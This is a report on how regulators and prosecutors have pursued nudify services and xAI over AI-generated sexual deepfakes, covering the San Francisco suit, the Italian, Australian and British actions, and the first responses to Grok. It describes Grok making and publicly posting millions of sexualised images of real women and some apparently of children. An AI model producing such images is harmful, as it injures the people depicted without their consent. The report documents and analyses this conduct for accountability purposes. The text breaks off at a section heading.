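# How regulators have used the law against AI developers over sexual deepfakes and other generated image abuse

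## What generated image abuse is and who can be held responsible

Generated image abuse is the use of artificial intelligence to make or alter sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or to make any sexual images of children. It came to public notice in December 2017, when users of the discussion site Reddit produced dozens of fake nude photographs of famous women. Eight years later, users of the social network X used Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to make thousands of sexualised pictures of women and girls. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes how hobbyists' face-swapping programs gave way to models owned by large companies over this period, while the people in the pictures remained mostly women and girls.

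A trade has grown up in nudify services, which are apps, sites and bots whose main purpose is to turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Authorities began taking their operators to court in 2024, and in January 2026 several authorities turned their attention to X and xAI. Most of the laws they have used were written for other targets, such as dishonest traders or websites that host other people's posts, and much of the legal argument comes from that mismatch.

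Intimate image abuse means making, sharing or threatening to share an intimate image of a person without their consent, whether the image is real or fake. American sources call such images nonconsensual intimate imagery. Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images that sexualise a child. A deepfake is a realistic fake image or recording. Campaigners avoid the phrase "deepfake pornography" because "pornography" suggests that the person shown agreed to it.

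### Adults and children

For sexual images of adults, the offence depends on consent and on what somebody did with the picture. A child cannot consent, so the picture itself is unlawful. According to a summary of British law by the communications regulator Ofcom (2026), possessing an intimate or sexual image of anyone under 18 is a crime whether or not the image is artificial. For adults, the crimes are sharing such an image without consent, threatening to share it and, since 6 February 2026, creating it or asking someone to create it. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against CSAM, says that even sexual cartoons and drawings of children can be illegal to possess.

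American law is less settled. The FBI warned the public in March 2024 that the federal ban on CSAM covers realistic computer-generated images. But the Supreme Court denied CSAM free-speech protection in *New York v. Ferber* (1982) in order to safeguard children, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) it struck down a law against computer-generated child pornography. Route Fifty (2025) reported that the *Ashcroft* ruling might complicate attempts to criminalise AI-made material. The doubt concerns wholly artificial images, since an altered photograph of a real child has a real victim.

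The TAKE IT DOWN Act, a federal law of May 2025, also treats adults and children differently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress, a prosecutor in a case about a fake image of an adult must prove that the defendant knowingly published it and either intended or caused harm. The prosecutor must also prove that the person depicted did not consent to publication and had not willingly exposed what the image shows in a public or commercial setting, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. If the image depicts a minor, the prosecutor need only prove that the defendant knowingly published it intending to humiliate, harass, degrade or abuse the child, or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

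### The chain behind one picture

In a hypothetical case, Anna works for an estate agency. A colleague copies her portrait from the firm's website and uses a phone app to make her appear undressed in it. He posts the result on a social network, where some of her clients see it.

Besides the colleague, several businesses had a part in this. One company built the image model, and another may have built an app around it. The social network spread the picture, an app store supplied the app, and a payment firm collected the subscription. In this report, a developer is any company that builds or controls the image-generating system, which includes both the model's maker and the app's operator. Ding et al. list a wider set of eleven categories of technology, including training datasets, search engines, advertising and web hosting.

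The colleague is the easiest to hold responsible. Under British law, he committed one offence by having the picture made and another by posting it, while the American federal statute makes the posting a crime. Anna might also be able to sue him under a right Congress gave victims in 2022, though the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether that right covers fakes.

Consumer protection law applies to the app's operator because it sells a service, and in Europe data protection law also applies because it processed Anna's portrait. The company behind the model is harder to pursue because an authority may not know which company it is. Operators of nudify apps say that they use generative AI but seldom say whose, and Ding and colleagues know of no study that connects the apps to the underlying models.

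Because the social network did not make the picture, its legal exposure comes from online safety law, which covers how well it assesses the risk of such images and how fast it removes them.

App stores and payment firms are the least directly involved in the harm, but they can cut off an app's customers and income in a day. Ding and colleagues report that a count from early 2026 found 55 apps with nudifying features in Google's store and 47 in Apple's, with a combined 705 million downloads and $117 million in revenue. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, wrote to both companies, arguing that they were in effect "aiding and abetting" the sale of explicit deepfakes, MacRumors (2026) reported. Chiu gave them 28 days to explain how they would comply and, according to TechSpot, warned of possible penalties of at least $25,000 per violation. Google said it had removed all five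 Android apps that Chiu's office had identified, and Apple said it had removed three.

It is unclear whether Chiu could win in court. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 American law, shields those who host other people's material, and it has protected an app store in a different setting. Law360's *Google Beats Suit Over 'Pig Butchering' App Scams, For Now* describes a September 2026 ruling in which a federal judge in California dismissed, with leave to amend, a suit over fraudulent investment apps in Google's store. The Global Platform for Child Exploitation Policy's *Briefly* also sets out an argument based on fairness. The stores already screen submissions, and some people think responsibility should rest entirely with an app's developer and the person who misuses it.

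### Four families of law

**Consumer protection law** forbids unfair, deceptive or unlawful business practices. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and some city attorneys enforce it. Under the FTC's tests, as described in Villanueva's *Section 230 After ‘@Grok Is This True?’* (2026), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to them. It is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, serious harm that people cannot reasonably avoid and that no benefit outweighs. California's Unfair Competition Law also covers business practices that break another law, so a city attorney can base a civil case on a criminal statute without a prior conviction. The San Francisco City Attorney's Office did this when it sued a group of nudify sites, citing laws against child pornography and revenge pornography. It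 asked the court to take the sites down, permanently bar the operators from the business and impose civil penalties. The weakness of consumer protection law is that enforcement depends on the officials in charge. Villanueva notes that the FTC has set aside one of its own 2024 judgments about an AI tool on the ground that it burdened innovation.

**Criminal and child safety law** has the heaviest sanctions, including imprisonment, fines and confiscation, and the highest standard of proof. Prosecutors must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt, including the defendant's state of mind. Under Britain's Protection of Children Act 1978, the Crown Prosecution Service says that a charge of "taking" an indecent image requires proof that the defendant did so deliberately and intentionally, while offering an image for others to acquire can count as distributing it. Criminal law works well against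 Anna's colleague, but it is harder to use against a company whose system answers thousands of requests with no employee watching, because prosecutors have to show who knew what, and when.

**Online safety laws**, chiefly Britain's Online Safety Act and the EU's Digital Services Act, require services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal or harmful content. The regulator has to prove that a service's systems failed. Ofcom's *Online Safety Enforcement Guidance* (2024) states that one harmful post would be unlikely to lead to action on its own, but that widespread harmful material, or material that stays up for a long time, counts as evidence. Ofcom can order specific changes and fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. It can also ask a court to make payment firms and advertisers withdraw from a service or, if that would not be enough, to make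 internet providers and app stores block it. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including those that come from a service's design, and the maximum fine is 6% of worldwide turnover.

The United States has no general regime of this kind. The closest is the removal rule in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which requires platforms to take down an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it. The rule took effect on 19 May 2026, and The National Law Review reported that the FTC, which enforces it, sent its first warning letters immediately. The criminal part of the act names "digital forgeries" separately but the removal part does not, so a court could read the removal duty as covering only authentic images. The Congressional Research Service also sets out good arguments that the duty covers forgeries.

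**Data protection law** applies because Anna's portrait is personal data, and so is a fake nude that people can recognise as her. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart, a company must have a legal basis for processing such data, build safeguards into its system and assess high risks beforehand. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* lists these among the questions in the Irish regulator's inquiry into Grok, and quotes the Italian authority's view that makers of deepfakes must also meet the stricter conditions for sensitive data. A regulator therefore does not have to prove that anyone published the image or meant any harm. It can order a company to stop processing or to erase data, and under the GDPR it can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Data protection law is of little use when the person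 in the picture does not exist.

### How a case runs

Ofcom's enforcement guidance sets out the usual sequence, and European cases are broadly similar. Officials first question the company and decide whether the matter is serious enough to justify the staff time. Ofcom may then open a formal investigation, which does not mean it has found a breach. During the investigation, it sends legally binding information requests and can fine a company just for failing to answer them fully.

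If Ofcom finds reasonable grounds to believe that the company broke its duties, it issues a provisional decision, called a "provisional notice of contravention", with any fine and remedies it proposes. Ofcom sends the company the evidence and normally gives it at least 20 working days to reply in writing. An oral hearing typically follows 10 to 20 working days after that deadline, so these two stages normally take six to eight weeks, and longer in complex cases. A senior official who took no part in the investigation makes the final decision. The final fine cannot be higher than the one in the provisional notice. A company that admits the breach can settle for a discount on the fine of up to 30% if talks begin before the provisional notice, and at most 10% once it has sent its written reply.

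The company can appeal to a court called the Upper Tribunal. Others with an interest in the decision may also try to appeal, and in 2026 the Tribunal Procedure Committee consulted on giving them three months to seek permission.

Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) explains that firms get at least 28 days to pay, after which Ofcom pursues the money as a debt. Collecting it is fairly simple if the firm has assets in Britain but hard if it does not, and some firms have organised themselves with this in mind. Ofcom cannot seek to block a site merely because its owner has not paid; the owner must still be breaking its duties.

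Interim measures, which are temporary orders made before a case ends, can avoid this delay. A British court can grant such an order if a breach is likely and the harm is too severe to wait. In American consumer protection cases, by contrast, the authority often sends a demand letter like Chiu's and tries to settle before filing a complaint for a judge to decide.

### When the company makes the picture

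Suppose that instead of installing an app, Anna's colleague asks the social network's own chatbot to alter the portrait, and the chatbot posts the result under his message. Anna's injury is the same, but much of the law fits this case badly because lawmakers assumed that users supply the content and companies carry it. That assumption is explicit in Section 230, which protects a service from being treated as the publisher of information that "another information content provider" supplied. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* (2026) describes the traditional reading as one in which a user posts and the platform is an intermediary.

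The statute also defines a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Villanueva, who writes about Grok's replies to users asking whether a video is genuine, draws on two appeal rulings on this point. In *Roommates.com* a housing site lost its immunity for discriminatory profiles because it had required users to answer the discriminatory questions, but it kept its immunity for an open comment box. In *Henderson* the court allowed claims over errors that a company had allegedly introduced while processing public records. Neither case involved images, but the reasoning seems to fit an altered photograph at least as well as a wrong answer about a video, because the user supplies a lawful portrait and a request, and the system adds the part that makes the picture unlawful.

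The companies argue that the system is a neutral tool and that the person who typed the request is to blame. Tech Policy Press replied that photo-editing software does not publish what its users make, whereas Grok posts its output directly to a social network. Ari Waldman, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, told Axios in *Grok's explicit images reveal AI's legal ambiguities* (2026) that immunity does not automatically apply to X when its own tools make the images. The law does not yet support a much firmer claim. In April 2026 Villanueva found no court that had set a clear rule for answers generated by a platform's own AI. The law firm Quinn Emanuel observes that in early cases about generative AI, judges have weighed claims about a system's design under ordinary legal principles without discussing Section 230. Miller (2026) reported in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images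 of minors could test limits* that a suit three Tennessee teenagers brought against xAI in March 2026 could force courts to address the question.

A company that lost its immunity would still be liable only if it had broken a legal duty, and many of the newer duties are again about sharing. The TAKE IT DOWN Act makes it a federal crime to "publish" certain intimate images but doesn't define the word, and the Congressional Research Service thinks a court could find that sending an image to one person is not publishing it. A chatbot that returns a picture only to the person who asked may therefore fall outside that offence. Britain's Online Safety Act similarly excludes most images from chatbots that neither search the web nor let users share content.

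State legislatures have mostly targeted individuals. Ding and colleagues read 63 state laws on intimate deepfakes and found five that explicitly target technology companies, some of them only as hosts. Two that cover the making of images take different approaches. Tennessee made it an offence to knowingly produce or distribute software designed to create such material. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of an image generator that somebody used to create it, if the developer lacked reasonable safeguards. The developer of a nudify app that nobody has used yet could therefore break Tennessee's law but not Arkansas's. If people have used a general-purpose chatbot to make these images, its developer could probably be liable under Arkansas's law but not Tennessee's.

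## Cases against small nudify services, 2024 to 2026

The companies in the first cases over generated image abuse sold fake nudes, so they could hardly blame users for misusing their products, as the maker of a general-purpose chatbot can. Most were protected by anonymity, and many by being abroad.

### The San Francisco suit

The first case began when two lawyers working for David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, read an article about teenage girls and AI-generated pornography. Chiu recalls in an interview, Mantzarlis's *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (2026), that they texted him the same weekend to ask whether they could investigate. He was surprised to learn that no other authority had gone after nudify sites.

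San Francisco City Attorney David Chiu announced the suit on 15 August 2024. It targeted the owners of 16 of the most visited nudify sites, which had received more than 200 million visits in the first half of that year, according to his office's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2024). The office blacked out the sites' names in the public copy. It could not identify the five owners of six of the sites, so it sued them as "Does", the placeholder that American courts accept until a plaintiff learns a defendant's identity.

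The San Francisco City Attorney's *Second Amended Complaint for Injunctive Relief and Civil Penalties* (2025) relies on section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, the core of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Because the section bans any "unlawful, unfair, or fraudulent" business practice, a plaintiff can use it to sue over violations of other statutes. The complaint alleges that every defendant violated two California civil statutes on sexual images, a California criminal statute on distributing them, and the federal law that created a right to sue over such images in 2022. For owners whose sites allegedly also produced images of children, it adds thirteen more provisions on obscenity and child pornography, nine of them federal.

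For every borrowed provision, the lawyers alleged in the alternative that the owner had aided and abetted someone else's breach. This matters because many of the provisions cover disclosing or distributing an image, and an owner might argue that it only returned a picture to a customer, who then spread it. The lawyers also argued that the business was "unfair" whether or not it broke another law, because the harm greatly outweighed any benefit.

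Chiu sued in the name of the People of the State of California, so he did not need a victim who could trace her picture to a particular site. He told Mantzarlis that such tracing is almost impossible, which is one reason victims have had little success suing on their own.

By March 2025, Chiu's office had identified the remaining site owners, partly by contacting the search engine and payment companies the sites relied on, according to ABC7 News' *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*. The new complaint named 22 sites. The table compares the complaint's allegations with the position Chiu described in February 2026.

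| Defendant | Location in the complaint | Sites | Alleged to produce images of children | Position in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol Ecom | Florida company based in Los Angeles | 7 | No | No settlement mentioned |
| Briver | New Mexico | 2 | Yes | Settled |
| Itai Tech | Britain | 5 | No | Default judgment expected |
| Defirex | Estonia | 1 | No | Default judgment expected |
| CodeBionic Labs | Estonia | 1 | No | Default judgment expected |
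| One individual | Estonia | 1 | Yes | No settlement mentioned |
| Two individuals | Spain | 2 | Yes | No settlement mentioned |
| Richard Tang | Illinois | 1 | Yes | Settled |
| Gaofan Xu | China | 2 | Yes | Chiu's office still trying to serve the claim |

Both defendants who settled were in the United States. The three companies facing default judgments, which a court issues when a defendant does not answer the claim, are British or Estonian. Location does not fully explain the outcomes, though, since Sol Ecom also has an American address.

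A default judgment can still be useful. When Chiu filed the case, Riana Pfefferkorn, a researcher at Stanford, pointed out in Fortune (2024) that if foreign owners did not appear in court, he could obtain orders covering the domain registrars, web hosts and payment firms that kept their sites running. His complaint asks for an injunction that would require these companies, and those that handle users' logins, to stop helping people reach the sites once they received notice of it.

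The San Francisco Superior Court approved the Briver settlement, the first in the case, on 30 May 2025, more than nine months after Chiu sued. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography* (2025), Briver agreed to pay $100,000 in civil penalties and accepted a permanent ban on operating such sites that also applies to its owners. Because the parties agreed on the judgment, the court did not have to decide whether Briver had broken any of the borrowed laws.

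The complaint sought $2,500 per violation, so $100,000 would cover 40 violations. One of Briver's two sites had received about 4.85 million visits in the first half of 2024. Not every visit was necessarily a violation, but the sum still looks small for a business of that size. The ban probably matters more to Chiu, since he could go back to court over a breach without proving the original case.

By June 2025, ten of the sites were offline or inaccessible from California, and by February 2026, 11 of the original 16 were. Court orders account for few of these. Some registrars and registries, the companies that sell and administer domain names, agreed to help take sites down while the case was running. Five sites belonging to Tang, Xu and the two owners in Spain were offline by March 2025, before any settlement. Chiu's lawyers told the court that these owners would probably reopen the sites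 or start others unless the court forbade it.

Chiu said the 11 sites were down "at least in California", so people elsewhere may still be able to use some of them. He did not count five of the original sites as closed.

No court has yet properly tested the legal theory. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reported that legal experts expected the litigation to raise wider questions about free speech under the First Amendment. A settlement or a default judgment doesn't answer those questions, because the court doesn't hear both sides argue them. Another city attorney could copy Chiu's complaint, but a well-funded defendant would probably fight it harder than these defendants have.

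### Italy's order against Clothoff

The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, moved faster. It opened an investigation on 6 August 2025 by sending a request for information to AI/Robotics Venture Strategy 3 Ltd., a British Virgin Islands company that operated the nudify service Clothoff, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italy*, an entry in a database of technology regulation. Eight weeks later, on 1 October, it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately.

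As Liguori and Ciapparelli (2025) explain in *The Italian Data Protection Authority blocks ClothOff*, the Garante found three kinds of breach of the GDPR:

- The company had no effective measures to keep minors off the service or to stop users from uploading photographs of children.
- It had no proper safeguards for the personal data in the uploaded pictures, including biometric data, which broke the principles of lawfulness, fairness and accountability.
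- It marked its output with the word "Fake", but so faintly that people could barely see it.

The Clothoff order was temporary. The GDPR lets an authority limit a company's use of data while an investigation continues, and the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen described the order as an interim protective measure. The blog also reported that the company had allegedly failed to give the Garante adequate documents. Nine months later, the Garante still called the limitation provisional in the press summary of its annual report, *Relazione sull’attività 2025* (2026), and mentioned no fine against the company.

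An urgent order took two months, but no penalty had been announced by the following July. A fine might have had little effect, because the company was in the British Virgin Islands, outside the EU, and a business that doesn't cooperate with an investigation is unlikely to pay voluntarily.

### Australia's warning and the services that came back

Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, instead relied on mandatory industry codes and standards for the worst kinds of online content. One of those standards applies directly to generative AI services with a high risk of producing child sexual abuse material, so the regulator could act against a nudify service for lacking safeguards.

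In eSafety's *Formal Warning* (2 September 2025), the commissioner found that a provider had broken several parts of the standard. The provider had no effective systems to deter or prevent the generation of child sexual exploitation material, and it could not automatically detect such material in its services' output. It had also failed to give Australian users information about the regulator.

The commissioner left the company's name out of the published warning to avoid advertising it, and said only that it was based in Britain. When eSafety announced the warning, it said the company's sites attracted about 100,000 Australian visitors a month and that schoolchildren had used them to make fake images of their classmates.

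A formal warning is a finding of breach and the first step in enforcement. It carries no fine, but if the company had ignored it, the commissioner could have asked a court for a penalty of up to A$49.5 million. The company instead withdrew three services from Australia, which eSafety announced on 27 November, twelve weeks after the warning.

By May 2026 the services had a new owner and had relaunched in Australia with extra safety measures, including compulsory age checks, according to eSafety (2026). This is better than a service changing its name and carrying on as before, but much less than closure. The regulator did not claim that the new measures would stop an adult from making a fake nude of another adult.

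The next Australian cases were about age checks from the start. In March 2026 new codes began to require services with pornography and other adult material to keep children out. Two months later the commissioner gave an Argentine company 14 days to comply, after it ignored an earlier approach. Its site received nearly 40,000 visits a month from Australia.

In June, three more services withdrew from Australia, as eSafety's *Another three 'nudifying' services go dark in Australia* reported. MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) reported that a total of seven of the country's most-used nudify services were either offline or complying. That is a good record for so small a market, but it shows only that these services stopped serving Australians or began checking their ages, and a company that withdraws from Australia can still serve customers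 elsewhere.

### Ofcom's fine

Ofcom's case is the narrowest of the four. In November 2025, Ofcom fined Itai Tech, one of the companies in the San Francisco suit, £50,000 for running a nudify site without effective age checks and another £5,000 for failing to answer a legal request for information. Ofcom had opened the investigation in May.

The fine was far below the £18 million that the Online Safety Act allows. It penalised Itai Tech for failing to check that its users were adults, as services that publish pornography in Britain must. The company would have committed the same breach if every woman pictured on its site had consented.

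Ofcom's rule and the Australian age codes protect children as visitors to these sites, which is a real benefit because many of the known cases involve pupils making images of other pupils. But neither rule would have stopped Anna's colleague, who made a fake nude from her work portrait in the earlier example, once he had proved his age. Lawmakers in several countries have since tried to fill this gap by banning the tools themselves. Australia's regulator can now issue removal and blocking notices against apps and sites used mainly to make fake nudes, according to Telecompaper's *Australia introduces faster online abuse takedowns and higher penalties*.

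### Companies that are easy to replace

Four authorities in four countries faced similar defendants. Several look like shell companies, which exist mainly on paper and can hide the people behind them. The San Francisco complaint lists an apartment as Sol Ecom's main place of business. Defirex and CodeBionic Labs share a registered address and a contact address in Tallinn. Itai OÜ, an Estonian company with a registered address in Serbia, was a defendant in August 2024 but was no longer listed as one by March 2025.

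Clothoff is the clearest example. In March 2025, Chiu's office alleged "on information and belief" that Sol Ecom, the Florida company, owned it. American lawyers use that phrase for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Seven months later, the Garante addressed its order to the company in the British Virgin Islands. Both may be right if the service changed hands or if one company owned the site and another ran it. Either way, an order against one company might not bind another.

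Renaming a site is even cheaper, because registering another web address costs a few dollars and takes minutes. Five of the seven sites that Chiu's office attributed to Sol Ecom had addresses that varied the name Clothoff. Even the fastest of these cases took eight weeks, so a regulator who pursues one address at a time will usually be behind.

These businesses needed other companies, however. According to the San Francisco complaint, customers signed in to many of the sites with Google, Apple, Discord or X accounts. They could apparently pay for some sites with cards, PayPal, Apple Pay or Cash App. Sites that publish sexual deepfakes also need other companies.

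Researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College examined 38 such sites in early 2026. Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026) reported that Cloudflare appeared most often as the host, Google as the supplier of security certificates and advertising, and Proton Mail as the email provider. The sites host images rather than make them, so the study offers little direct evidence about nudify tools, but those tools depend on outside companies in a similar way.

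The dependence has limits. Tang's and Xu's sites allegedly took only cryptocurrency, for instance, so pressure on card companies would not have reached them.

### The turn to app stores

In August 2025, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, joined 47 attorneys general in sending letters to search and payment companies, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta to Companies* (2025). The attorneys general asked what the companies were doing about nonconsensual deepfakes and urged them to do more.

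Australia's commissioner raised concerns with Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, that Australians had downloaded models from it to make child sexual exploitation material. The company then changed its terms. People who upload models must now take steps to reduce that risk, and Hugging Face must enforce the rule when it learns of a breach. If it does not, the regulator can pursue the company. The new terms apply to the supply of models, an earlier stage than any of the cases against nudify sites reached, but they don't affect copies that people have already downloaded.

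California then strengthened its law with AB 621, which the governor signed in October 2025. In the version that California Assembly staff analysed, a company that receives evidence that it is serving a deepfake pornography business has 30 days to stop. Public prosecutors can seek $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 if the company acted with malice. The lower figure is ten times what Chiu had sought from the nudify sites under the Unfair Competition Law, and the same as the minimum penalty he later mentioned to Apple and Google.

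In August 2024, the Associated Press report in Fortune described the nudify apps as unavailable in phone app stores. Ding and colleagues cite a January 2026 count of nudifying apps in the two stores. The Tech Transparency Project, the research arm of the American nonprofit Campaign for Accountability, made the count by searching both stores and testing the apps on AI-generated pictures of women who do not exist.

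The project's revenue figure of $117 million needs more caution than the count. It is an estimate from AppMagic, a company that tracks app sales, not a figure from Apple's or Google's accounts. It includes everything the apps earned, and many were general face-swapping or picture-editing programs whose customers may have paid for something harmless, so it probably overstates what people spent on fake nudes in these apps. It also doesn't cover the whole trade, because it leaves out websites like those in the San Francisco suit and any apps the researchers missed.

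When the project looked again in April, searches for words such as "nudify" still led customers to these apps, and Apple and Google also ran advertisements for similar ones, according to Bloomberg Government's *Apple, Google Offer ‘Nudify’ Apps Despite Policies Against Them* (2026). In May a coalition of 55 campaign groups asked state attorneys general to take legal action against the two companies, according to one of its members, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026).

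In mid-July, Chiu sent cease-and-desist letters naming 13 apps, eight in Apple's store and five in Google's. Most presented themselves as face-swapping tools, TechSpot reported, but Chiu's investigators found that they could also put a person's face on an explicit image or generate a fake nude. The letters also demanded that Apple and Google end their dealings with the developers.

Chiu had already accused the sites' owners of "aiding and abetting", and the letters make the same accusation against the app stores. He based it on the stores hosting the apps, processing in-app payments and keeping a commission. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google’s profits* (2026) interprets the letters as an argument more about payment systems than about content moderation. That emphasis may be deliberate, because Section 230 protects hosting, while taking a share of the money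 is arguably the store's own conduct. The letters make allegations and impose no penalty, and no court has ruled on their argument.

The two companies said they had removed eight of the 13 apps between them. Both already had policies against such apps, so the letters at least made them apply their own rules. Chiu's suit against the site owners had taken 18 months to close 11 sites, while his letters got eight apps removed in a fraction of that time. The results are not quite equal, because a developer can submit a new app under another name, and removing an app does not close a website.

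## The Grok episode and the first weeks of government response, December 2025 to January 2026

Small nudify services depend on other companies to host them, take their payments and bring them customers. xAI needed much less outside help because it made the image model, ran the Grok chatbot and owned X, the social network where Grok posted its pictures. In July 2025 it had released a new version of its image and video tool with a "spicy" mode that removed protections on adult content, according to *X focuses its automated enforcement on child protection in the UK* (2026), an article from Open Terms Archive, which tracks companies' terms of service. The mode did not by itself make Grok a nudify service, because adult content need not show a real person. But having named the looser setting "spicy", xAI would find it hard to argue that it did not expect sexual requests.

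Grok's public account on X probably mattered more. Users could mention it in a reply to someone else's post and ask it to alter the picture there, and it posted the result publicly. On 29 December, X also added a feature for editing real photographs, as Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images* reported. If Anna, from the earlier example, had posted her portrait on X, her colleague could have made the fake with a single reply, and it would have appeared under her post.

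The research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January. Bouchaud (2026), in *Grok Unleashed*, found that 95% of them were replies, nearly all by someone other than the original poster. At least a quarter of the 50,000 were requests for an image.

Use of Grok to generate images rose sharply after 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini and another that put a woman's undressed body on a SpaceX rocket. In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for fake sexual videos, held 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. On 6 January, X's head of product,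 Nikita Bier, announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images.

### Measuring the surge

The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit that Musk sued in 2023 over its research on hate speech on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026.

CCDH took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok posted in the 11 days from 29 December. It classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and judged that 101 of these probably showed children, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. From those shares, CCDH estimated that Grok posted 3,002,712 sexualised images in total, 23,338 of which probably showed children.

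Those totals are less exact than they look. For a random sample of this size, the 95% margin of error on the 65% share is about 0.7 percentage points either way, or some 30,000 images, which is small compared with three million. The figure for children is less certain because it is based on only 101 pictures, and the same kind of calculation gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

The bigger uncertainty is in how CCDH classified the images. It used an AI tool, and its definition covered any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, as well as sexual poses and depictions of sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that CCDH did not examine the prompts. The total therefore mixes altered photographs of real people with figures that Grok invented, and it does not distinguish people who objected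 from people who didn't. Musk's picture of himself in a bikini, for example, would apparently count. Some unknown part of the three million was therefore not generated image abuse.

Conger and her colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% were sexualised images of women, which comes to at least 1.8 million over nine days. CCDH's total was much higher because it also counted men and children. Its figure for women was almost two million, roughly the same as Conger's, though the two teams used different methods and slightly different dates.

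Bouchaud's earlier, smaller study covered 20,000 images that Grok made for about 8,500 users between 25 December and 1 January. Google's Gemini model classed 53% of them as showing people in minimal clothing, 81% of whom appeared to be women, and a manual check of 100 images gave similar proportions. Most of those days came before Musk's post, so if the sample was spread fairly evenly across them, sexualised images made up about half of Grok's output before the volume multiplied. Only 6% of the images showed a recognisable public figure, so most of the people in them were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

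Bouchaud also found that 2% of the images, sexual or not, showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Checking that group by hand, Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or young women in minimal clothing, or 0.15% of the sample. CCDH classed 0.5% of its sample as sexualised images of children. The later dates of the CCDH sample, its broader definition or errors in estimating people's ages could each explain the gap.

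These are estimates, not legal findings, and Bouchaud stated that the study made no legal assessment. A fake picture of a woman in a bikini may be a crime in one country and lawful in another. But CCDH also found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still on X on 15 January, which bears directly on X's duties as a platform.

### The first notices and the paywall

xAI was silent at first. Many people had read an "apology" from Grok for an image of two young girls, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that the chatbot had generated the text because a user asked for it. Text produced in that way is not an admission by the company, and it is poor evidence of what happened.

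X responded in the first days of January by putting the responsibility on users. It said anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content". This was the neutral-tool argument again, since it treated Grok as another way of uploading a picture.

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology sent X a notice on 2 January 2026. LiveLaw's *Union Govt Writes To X Corp Over Alleged Misuse Of 'Grok' AI* (2026) reported that the ministry alleged a "serious failure of platform-level safeguards" and ordered X to review how Grok handled prompts, images and outputs. X also had to remove unlawful material, suspend offending accounts and report back within 72 hours. The ministry's main threat was the loss of protection under Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act, which shields platforms from liability for what users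 post if they exercise due diligence. Without that protection, X and its officers could face prosecution under several laws, including India's statute on sexual offences against children.

X asked for more time, and the ministry moved the deadline to 5 pm on 7 January, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Extends Deadline for X to Submit Report on Grok AI* (2026). X replied that day. Tech Policy Press' *India cautiously locks horns with X over Grok undressing controversy* reported that the reply described X's takedown policies at length but gave neither details of what the company had removed nor a plan for future safeguards, and that the government asked for more information. Unnamed Indian officials later told reporters that X had accepted its mistake and that about 3,500 pieces of content and over 600 accounts had been removed, ThePrint reported. The ministry had also asked about the system's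 design, but on that point the officials offered only an assurance that X would not allow obscene imagery in future.

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical and moderation safeguards. X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied mainly on user reports. SoyaCincau's *Grok restricted in Malaysia as X fails to implement safeguards* (2026) reported that the commission rejected this approach because it did not address the risks created by the tool's design. User reports also come only after someone has made and posted an image.

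Britain's Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January.

The company made its first change on 8 January, when X limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers. Conger and her colleagues reported that this greatly reduced the number of images. Engadget's reporter wrote that the change had merely made the abuse a premium feature. Payment details might make an abuser easier to trace, but subscribers could still make the same pictures.

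### Three countries block Grok

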